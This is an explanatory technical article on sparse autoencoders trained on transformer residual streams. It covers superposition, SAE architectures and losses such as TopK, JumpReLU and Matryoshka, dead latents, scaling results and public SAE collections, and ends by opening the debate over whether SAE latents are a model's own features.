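# Sparse autoencoders on the transformer residual stream, and whether their units should be called features

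## The residual stream and the idea that models store more concepts than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. For a language model, it takes the list of numbers the model has computed at some point in a text and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned set of thousands or millions. Many of these directions respond to something a person can recognise, such as a famous landmark or a grammatical role, and much of the field calls them "features". Researchers disagree about whether that name is justified, and the disagreement begins with how a language model stores information.

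Nearly all current language models are transformers, which predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. A transformer starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention moves information between positions. At the word "it", for example, an attention block may copy in information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP block treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are its neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

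Neither kind of block replaces the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds that output back in, so the vector at a token is a running sum:

x = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

Here x₀ is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They describe it as a communication channel because every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), the stream holds 2,304 numbers per token and runs through 26 layers, so the final vector is a sum of 53 terms.

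The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and so do the neurons in the later layers. Elhage and colleagues expected such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret. In *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the stream with an SAE's approximation hurt the model's predictions more than doing the same to one block's output. They attributed this to the stream's position between all earlier and all later layers.

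### Why the coordinates mean nothing in particular

There is little reason to expect any one of the 2,304 numbers in the stream to track a concept, such as whether the text is in French. Suppose we multiply everything that enters the stream by a rotation matrix R, and multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the reverse rotation Rᵀ. A block with reading matrix W now receives WRᵀRx, which equals Wx because the two rotations cancel. The model computes the same thing as before with different numbers in the stream, and whatever a single coordinate used to represent now generally lies along a direction that mixes several coordinates.

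Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a 200-million-parameter model after altering its normalisation step to treat all directions alike. The model's prediction error, about 3.02 nats, hardly changed, and changing the random seed for training makes a much larger difference. In an ordinary trained model, however, the coordinates do not look interchangeable. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values. When they trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the blocks, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models predicted equally well, so the models do not need them. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

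In an MLP layer, by contrast, the axes matter, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis gives training some incentive to align concepts with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

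### Polysemantic neurons and concepts as directions

Neurons in language models mostly align poorly with individual concepts. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single coherent concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Image-recognition networks contain some monosemantic neurons, such as ones that respond to curves, but many of their neurons are polysemantic. In large language models, monosemantic neurons seem to be rare.

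A neuron can be polysemantic, responding to several concepts, even when the model stores no more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two concepts stored along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts do not interfere, and a rotation separates them perfectly.

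The example takes for granted that concepts correspond to directions, and this assumption has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the activation for a text x is approximately

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + f₃(x)w₃ + …

where each f measures how strongly some property is present ("is in French", "mentions a dog") and each w is a fixed direction. "Feature" here means the property, though its definition is unsettled: the toy-model paper weighs three and commits itself firmly to none. Only the last step is linear. Working out that a passage mentions a dog may take many layers of nonlinear computation, and the hypothesis concerns how the model stores the answer once it has one.

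The best-known evidence for linear features comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument is that if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step, by an inner product, whereas a more complicated encoding would take several. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that these arguments combine, that models store features linearly and that later layers can read them linearly. The assumption that each feature has one direction may also be too narrow, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the linear hypothesis to allow for features that occupy several dimensions.

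### Fitting more features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If each concept in Gemma 2 2B had its own perpendicular direction, the model could represent only 2,304 concepts at any one layer, which seems far too few for a model that stores information about many languages, people and places. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

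High-dimensional spaces can have room for more concepts than dimensions because, for any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, a standard result that *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out for this setting. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/48, or 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular. A counting argument guarantees at least ten billion directions such that every pair has a cosine between -0.2 and 0.2. But with a tolerance of 0.1, the same argument guarantees only about 300 directions, fewer than the 2,304 exactly perpendicular ones the space contains.

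Even when a space has room for many directions, the features stored along them may not be usable, because overlapping directions interfere with each other. In an example based on one in Shi and colleagues, three features in a plane are represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Any two have an inner product of −½. We store the three feature values by multiplying each vector by its value and adding the results. We read them back by taking the inner product of the sum with each vector and applying ReLU.

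| Values stored | Sum in the plane | Inner products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the interference is all negative, so ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are active with strengths a and b, their readings are a − b/2 and b − a/2. If the strengths are equal, the right pair is still identified, but both values are halved. If one strength is half the other or less, the weaker feature reads as zero. A slower procedure could still recover both values exactly by searching for the combination of at most two vectors, with positive weights, that produces the given point, since each point has only one such combination. When all three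 features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no procedure can distinguish this from no features being active.

Interference can also inflate a reading. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of five directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart as in a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring directions are active together, the reading for each is 1.31 instead of 1.

Such errors are tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most tokens. Suppose 100 features of strength 1 are active along random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Interference then typically shifts any one reading by about 0.2, so a feature of strength 1 is still easy to detect. If 2,304 features were active, the noise would be as large as the signal.

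The capacity of a layer therefore depends on how many features are active at once and how they are read. In the results that Shi and colleagues review, the width needed for a single linear map to read back every combination of k active features grows nearly as the square of k, while a slower sparse-optimisation method needs a width roughly proportional to k. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. This fits the finding in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even when the next layer has to read them linearly.

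### What the toy models showed

This geometry doesn't show whether training ever produces such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues tested that in 2022 with networks small enough to plot. They generated artificial data in which each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compressed the features into fewer numbers, and the network was trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The loss function penalized errors more heavily on features the researchers had marked as important.

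With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data. The ReLU lets the network store more because it sets negative interference to zero, so two features in opposite directions add error only when they occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate the gain for two on-or-off features that share one dimension in this way. If each is active 1% of the time, a readout with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout recovers half.

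The switch between dropping a feature, giving it its own dimension and letting it share one was abrupt, like a phase change in physics. The networks could also compute with features in superposition. One learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs with 40 neurons. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the core storage results.

When two features always occurred together and the network was short of dimensions, it sometimes merged them, storing their sum and discarding their difference. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to read concepts back out, because the activations then contain a mixture of the two features the experimenters put in rather than each one separately.

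The experimenters could check this because they had made the features themselves. Nobody has a list of a language model's features. Elhage and colleagues thought it likely that superposition occurs in real networks, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other regular shapes. Their evidence from real models was that polysemantic neurons appear roughly where the theory predicts, for example in the first MLP layer of language models, which may have to distinguish the English "die" from the German "die" and so needs many rare features. This evidence is suggestive, but rotated axes can also make neurons polysemantic, and the residual stream has no neurons to inspect. For the stream, the argument relies more on its limited number of dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and its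 application to MLP neurons was directly challenged the same year.

### Getting the directions back

If the hypothesis holds for the stream, then in the notation of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), each activation equals Az, where A is a matrix whose columns are the feature directions and z is a long list of non-negative values, nearly all of them zero. Researchers can observe the activations but don't know A or z.

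If researchers knew A, they could find z with well-understood methods from compressed sensing. When both are unknown, the problem is called sparse dictionary learning, which is older than transformers and comes from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, modelled a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns. They adjusted the weights and patterns together to minimise the sum of two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty that favours solutions in which few weights are far from zero. From patches of 12 by 12 pixels they obtained 144 patterns. Most were small oriented edges and stripes, which were not built into the procedure and which resemble what cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied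 the case relevant to superposition, in which the patterns outnumber the dimensions of the input.

Sparsity may give the problem a definite answer. Without it, countless pairs of A and z reproduce the same activations equally well. With it, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that if features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any rival set of directions that is also efficient in size and in length of description must use at least twice as many directions for some input. The paper's informal version is that any dictionary with one word fewer that can still describe every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation. The requirement for varied combinations is strong, because the proof needs every combination of features to occur, and many never will in real text.

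Elhage and colleagues noted that nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. They also noted that for a large model, the data would form a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, which would have to be factored into a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger still. An SAE attempts this approximately, with relatively little compute. It assumes that each vector in the stream is a sparse sum of unknown directions, and uses a small network to try to recover those directions from the vectors alone.

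## How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation into a long and mostly zero code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of the activation. In slightly different notation, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the baseline design as:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

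x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The input x is the residual-stream vector at one token, and M is the SAE's width. The encoder first subtracts a bias b, which starts near the centre of a sample of activations, so the rest of the network only has to represent how this token differs from a typical one. For each latent, the encoder then takes the inner product of the centred activation with that latent's row of the matrix W and adds the latent's own bias from c. The result is the latent's pre-activation. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, which gives the latent's value zᵢ. The decoder multiplies each latent's fixed direction dᵢ by zᵢ, sums the results and adds b back.

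The hidden layer of an SAE is much wider than its input, but the SAE limits how many latents may be active. Gao and colleagues call this layer a "sparse bottleneck", a term that can mislead because a conventional autoencoder compresses its input through a narrower hidden layer. An SAE with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B's stream of 2,304 numbers is 32 times wider than the stream and has about 340 million weights for a single layer of the model. With an L0 of 160, about 0.2% of the latents are active on an average token, so the decoder has to rebuild 2,304 numbers from 160 values and the identity of the latents they belong to.

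Without the sparsity constraint, reconstruction would be trivial. The SAE could use two latents for each coordinate of the stream, one for its value and one for its negative. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for any number x, these 4,608 latents would reproduce every activation exactly. But about 2,304 of them would be active on every token, and they would be no easier to interpret than the original coordinates.

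### The loss, and why it shrinks the values

Training adjusts the weights, biases and decoder directions to minimise the following loss over a large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes the latents' values towards zero. Researchers care about the number of active latents, L0, and would rather penalise it directly. But L0 changes in whole steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

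An SAE can lower its L1 penalty without making the code any sparser. If it halves every value zᵢ and doubles the length of every direction dᵢ, the penalty falls by half, but the reconstruction and the number of active latents stay the same. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. The usual fix is to rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. An alternative is to multiply each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of dᵢ, so that shrinking zᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to match no longer lowers the penalty.

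Even with unit-length directions, the penalty distorts the values. Suppose an activation is exactly 2d, where d is the direction of one latent, and set the biases to zero. If the latent takes the value a and λ is 0.2, the loss is

(2 − a)² + 0.2a

The slope of the loss, −2(2 − a) + 0.2, is zero at a = 1.9. The loss is 0.39 there and 0.40 at the correct value of 2, so minimizing the loss gives the wrong value. More generally, a strength of s comes out as s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, this reduction of 0.1 hardly matters for a strong latent, but it shrinks a strength of 0.3 by a third and sets any strength below 0.1 to zero.

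This effect is known as shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured it in trained SAEs and found that the reconstructions were systematically too small, and more so at higher λ. Scaling the values back up afterwards doesn't necessarily correct this, because the SAE also learned its encoder and decoder directions under the penalty.

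### Deciding which latents are active

The encoder determines which latents are active and estimates how strongly. Determining which latents are active requires some pressure towards sparsity, but the L1 penalty also applies that pressure to the estimates of strength, which causes shrinkage.

The gated SAE separates deciding whether a latent is active from estimating its value. It computes two numbers for each latent. The latent is active only if the first number, the gate, is positive. The second goes through a ReLU and supplies the value. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because a gate that is either open or shut has no slope, the reconstruction error can't train it directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second task, reconstructing the activation from the positive gate numbers with a frozen copy of the decoder. This trains the gates to open when a latent is useful.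 The two computations share their directions and differ only in scale and bias, so the design adds only two parameters per latent, but each training step takes 50% more compute. To make up for that, the comparison SAEs were 50% wider. The gated SAEs still typically needed only half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, and their reconstructions were no longer too small.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The loss is the squared error alone, with no term that shrinks the surviving values.

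Another option is a threshold. Suppose that 160 latents of strength 1 are active along random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and the encoder reads each latent by an inner product with its own direction. Interference then shifts a typical reading by about 0.26. Roughly half of the 73,568 inactive latents would read above zero, so a plain ReLU would let through nearly 37,000 false positives. Ignoring readings below 0.8 cuts these to fewer than 100, at the price of missing about a fifth of the latents that really are active. (Trained directions are not random, and a trained encoder can adapt to them, so these figures only illustrate the problem.)

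A ReLU can impose such a threshold if its bias is −0.8, but then a latent that would be 1 comes out as 0.2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ, and the penalty is λ times the number of active latents. In the earlier example, the loss becomes (2 − a)² + 0.2 for any positive a and is lowest at a = 2.

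The threshold θ is hard to train because a small change in it almost never affects the loss on a single activation. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, because a small rise in θ switches the latent off on a few more tokens. The JumpReLU method estimates the slope of this average from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. Switching the latent off on such a token lowers the sparsity penalty by λ and adds some squared error. If the latent's value was already the best one for its direction, the added error is θ², so the threshold settles where θ² = λ. The SAE keeps values above the threshold at full size.

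A drawback of TopK, which Gao and colleagues acknowledged, is that it uses the same number of latents on every token, however simple or complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number vary by selecting the largest values across a whole batch instead of for each token. With k = 160 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the 655,360 largest of about 302 million values. A token's code then depends on the other tokens in its batch, which would be awkward in use, so after training the SAE switches to a fixed threshold, the average across batches of the smallest value kept.

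The table below applies these rules to two tokens and four latents. Every rule starts from the same pre-activations.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.5 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
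| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps two latents on each token, so it drops a fairly strong one from token A and keeps a weak one on token B. BatchTopK has the same average L0 but keeps three latents on A and one on B, as the JumpReLU threshold does.

On Gemma 2 9B, at the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than gated ones and at least as accurately as TopK ones. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK beat TopK at every k tested. It also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but disturbed the model's predictions less only at k = 16. These gains did not make the latents noticeably easier to understand. In a blinded comparison, raters found gated and baseline latents similarly interpretable, and the JumpReLU study reported the same for JumpReLU, TopK and gated latents.

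In the designs so far, all the latents share one objective, and nothing encourages some of them to be general and others specific. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once, for example the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all these dictionaries. The first 2,000 latents must therefore reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own, which favours broad and common patterns, and the later latents fill in detail. One aim is to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent activates instead of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover.

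### What the encoder misses

All of these encoders compute one inner product for each latent, then apply a rule for what to keep. The three vectors at 120 degrees from the previous section, used here as decoder directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, show what this can miss. In this example, the biases are zero and the encoder is tied to the decoder, meaning that it computes each latent's inner product using that latent's own decoder direction.

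As before, a single active direction causes no trouble: x = 2d₁ gives the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder recovers x exactly.

If x = 2d₁ + d₂, then x is (1.5, 0.87) and the inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is now (1.5, 0, 0). The second latent is 0 although d₂ is present in x, and the first is 1.5 instead of 2. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75. With the same decoder, the code (2, 1, 0) would give no error and have only two active latents.

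Untying the encoder, so that its directions can differ from the decoder's, doesn't solve this in general. The correct value of the first latent at a point (p, q) is p + q/√3 if the point is made from d₁ and d₂, but p − q/√3 if it is made from d₁ and d₃. An encoder row computes a single linear function wherever its latent is active, so it can't match both. Getting every pair right would require the slower search over combinations, which the SAE avoids for speed.

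Large SAEs also lose some accuracy because their encoders don't find the best latent values. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, kept the encoder's choice of active latents, and searched for the values that would best reconstruct each activation. The error fell noticeably for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The improved values were higher on average in the ReLU SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but not in the TopK SAEs. Because the search never changed which latents were active, it didn't measure how often the encoder chose the wrong ones. The encoder may leave a concept's latent at zero on a token where the concept is present, even if the dictionary contains the right direction for it.

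### Training data and dead latents

To collect training data, researchers run text through the language model and record the residual stream at one layer, which gives one vector per token. The SAE receives each vector on its own, without the text it came from or any labels.

The amount of training text varies widely. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, from October 2026, describes BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for their largest SAE. Gao and colleagues split their text into 64-token stretches, and warned that these might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The type of text also matters. For chat-tuned models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, took SAEs trained on ordinary text and trained them further on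 the models' replies to real users' prompts.

A few activations can dominate the squared error because they are far larger than the rest. The first token of a text often produces such an activation. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba discarded extremely large activations before training. Gao and colleagues instead scaled every activation to length 1, so that each counts equally.

Many latents stop activating during training and never recover. A latent that is never active doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error can't be used to improve it. Researchers commonly call a latent dead if it has not activated in the last 10 million tokens. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it, and they noted that Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had only 12 million live latents. Dead latents waste compute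 and leave an SAE with fewer usable latents than its stated width.

An early remedy for dead latents was to pause training at intervals and restart them with new weights. Gao and colleagues used two other methods. First, they initialized each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, though the two could diverge during training. Second, they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error x − x̂ left by the live latents. It uses only the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and adds their squared error to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32. This increases training compute by about 10%. In their largest SAE only 7% of the latents were dead, though that is still more than a million. The Qwen team used the same auxiliary loss with the same weight and reported negligible numbers of dead latents in almost all of its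 SAEs.

Some latents have the opposite problem and fire on more than a tenth of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more of these latents than gated SAEs do, and people find these latents harder to interpret. An SAE with 131,072 latents has fewer than 80 of them. McDougall and colleagues removed them entirely by adding a penalty on latents that fire too often.

### Choosing the width and L0

The two main settings of an SAE are its width and its L0. At a fixed width, allowing more active latents lowers the error. In one set of SAEs with 65,536 latents on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, raising the number of active latents (k) from 40 to 320 raised the explained variance from 82% to 90%, which removed a little under half of the unexplained variance.

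A good score means little when L0 or the SAE's width is very large. As L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the stream, an SAE can score well by finding the directions of greatest variance and using them on nearly every token. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with a 768-dimensional stream. At k = 512, many latents were active very often and were noticeably harder to interpret. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate direction for every possible activation. Its code would be as sparse as possible but would reveal no structure. Low error at a low L0 is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it can't establish that the latents correspond to anything in the model.

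In 2024, Gao and colleagues studied how the error depends on these settings in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They trained TopK SAEs on the stream five-sixths of the way through the network. For n latents with k active, they fitted this formula to the fraction of variance left unexplained:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second term doesn't depend on width. At k = 32, the formula gives about 42% unexplained variance for 131,072 latents and 30% for 16.8 million. Unexplained variance at this k never falls below 20%, however wide the SAE is.

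That floor comes from fitting a curve to a limited range of SAEs, and it can't hold indefinitely as SAEs get wider, because an infinitely wide one could in principle reach zero error. Still, including the floor made the formula fit substantially better. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations may contain some other kind of structure, or in the extreme case plain noise, that sparse sums of directions capture poorly. If they are right, this method can't recover some of what the stream contains, and a list of latents would leave out part of what the model represents.

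Wider SAEs also need more training data. The number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4, so an SAE ten times wider needs four to four and a half times as much text. Larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error. The largest SAE in the study, with 16 million latents, showed that the method could run at that scale. However, Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train it to convergence, and replacing GPT-4's activations with its reconstructions made the model's predictions considerably worse.

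### Public collections of SAEs

Few research groups can afford to train SAEs for every layer of a large model, and much of the field therefore relies on SAEs released by companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It uses JumpReLU SAEs with Matryoshka training. Every layer has residual-stream SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, at L0 targets of 10 and 100. Four layers in each model have more options, with widths of up to a million latents and L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Each SAE has separate versions for the base and chat models.

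Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026. It covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It includes two TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of each model, 544 in total. The SAEs have from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents and an L0 of either 50 or 100. The widest are for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token. SAEs for these models are up to 64 times as wide as the stream, compared with 16 times for the other models.

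The researchers chose the figures of 256,000 features at a layer and 100 active on an average token, which is why both numbers are round. Nobody measured them as properties of Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on a reliable way to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the post that accompanied the release, mentions that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. In the technical paper, the team expresses more interest in using SAEs to debug strange model behaviour than in designing new architectures.

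### The same information at neighbouring layers

Most SAEs are trained on a single layer. The residual stream is a running sum, so if an early layer adds a vector indicating that the text is in French, that vector is still part of the sum several layers later unless another layer cancels it. SAEs trained separately on those layers may each learn a latent for the same information.

When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a dictionary for several layers at once by combining latents from single-layer SAEs, many of the latents they picked from different layers stood for more or less the same concept. They avoided these duplicates by working upwards from the earliest layer. Whenever they chose a latent, they ruled out the latents in later layers whose encoders responded most strongly to its decoder direction.

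In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the residual stream at all layers, treating the vector from each layer as a separate training example. They worked mainly with the Pythia models. Activations at neighbouring layers pointed in similar directions, more so in larger models, so they expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active at all later layers for that token.

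Over 10 million tokens, most latents fired at several layers. Depending on the model, variation within individual latents made up 54% to 88% of the total variation in the layers at which latents fired. But on a single token, a latent was usually active at just one layer, and only about 1% to 10% of its variation remained. A latent might fire at layer 5 on one token and at layer 15 on another, but rarely at both on the same token. Translating every layer into coordinates closer to those of the final layer left this pattern broadly unchanged.

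Lawson and colleagues conclude that representations drift across layers, which makes it harder to follow one variable through the network. The SAE may account for part of this result. It kept only the 32 largest latents at each layer, and activation vectors grow longer with depth, so a contribution that stays the same size could drop out of the top 32 as others are added.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the repetition before training. They choose a few layers and fit a linear map, with a constant, that predicts the activation h₂ at one chosen layer from the activation h₁ at the previous one. The later SAE then trains only on what the prediction leaves over:

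r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

A residualized SAE rebuilds the full activation by applying the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and adding the output of the later SAE. The maps alone explained a large share of the variation at the later layers, though less when the layers were further apart.

On Pythia-1.4B, residualized SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the original variance, while ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90%. But the residualized SAEs' dictionaries were less repetitive. At k = 80, the average cosine between a decoder direction and its closest neighbour was 0.19, compared with 0.22 for ordinary SAEs. When Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at several layers of Gemma 2 9B in one pass, the residualized SAEs did roughly half as much damage to the model's predictions as ordinary ones. On Pythia, however, ordinary SAEs did less damage in the same kind of test at the lowest L0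 settings, and they were usually better for removing an unwanted association from a classifier without harming the rest of it.

The training target also changes what a latent can represent. At layer 18 of Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream, including what earlier layers added, while a residualized SAE is trained to reconstruct only the part that a linear map from layer 12 does not predict.

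## The view that the latents are the model's own features

This view holds that an SAE's latents are the language model's own features. On this view, the model already stores each concept along its own direction, and the SAE's decoder directions approximate those directions. The loss function only rewards the SAE for rebuilding activations from a few latents, whether or not those latents are meaningful, so proponents infer the view from what they find in trained SAEs. Anthropic wrote in its *Interpretability info sheet* that dictionary learning "allows us to decipher the features that are represented inside a model".

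The argument starts from the superposition hypothesis, which says that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions. If that is right, a method that breaks activations into sums of a few directions should find those features. Many of the resulting latents respond to something a person can recognise, although training did nothing to favour this. Amplifying a latent often changes the model's output in the way its apparent meaning suggests, and similar latents appear in separately trained models. The table lists what proponents infer from each observation and which tests bear on that inference.

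| Observation | Inference | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | The directions that rebuild activations from few latents are the ones the model uses | Whether there is one correct set of latents |
| Recognisable | A direction with a clear meaning is unlikely to be an accident of the method | Whether latents beat random baselines and can be given accurate labels |
| Causal when amplified | Later layers respond to the direction | Whether the model computes with the latents at their ordinary strengths |
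| Recurring across models | The latents reflect more than one training run | Whether the same latents return when the SAE's random seed or width changes |

### From short sums to the model's own directions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that activations are sparse sums of "ground truth" features, and look for a dictionary that contains a close match for each feature. They had some reason to expect success, because theory and earlier experiments with artificial data had shown that an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data.

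In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues argued for using an SAE instead of a more powerful method, even though the SAE's one-step encoder makes reconstruction worse. Their concern was that a more powerful method might extract features from the activations that the model itself can't access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, and a transformer is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder is a matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function, much like the first half of an MLP block, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

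Even so, the model's MLP blocks may not read every direction that they could read. The L1 penalty can also produce latents that don't match how the model stores information. Suppose a model represents "this token is *the*" and "this text is about physics" separately, along two perpendicular directions of length 1, each with strength 1. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct the activation with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them, with a value of √2, reconstructs it just as well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours a latent for "*the* in physics".

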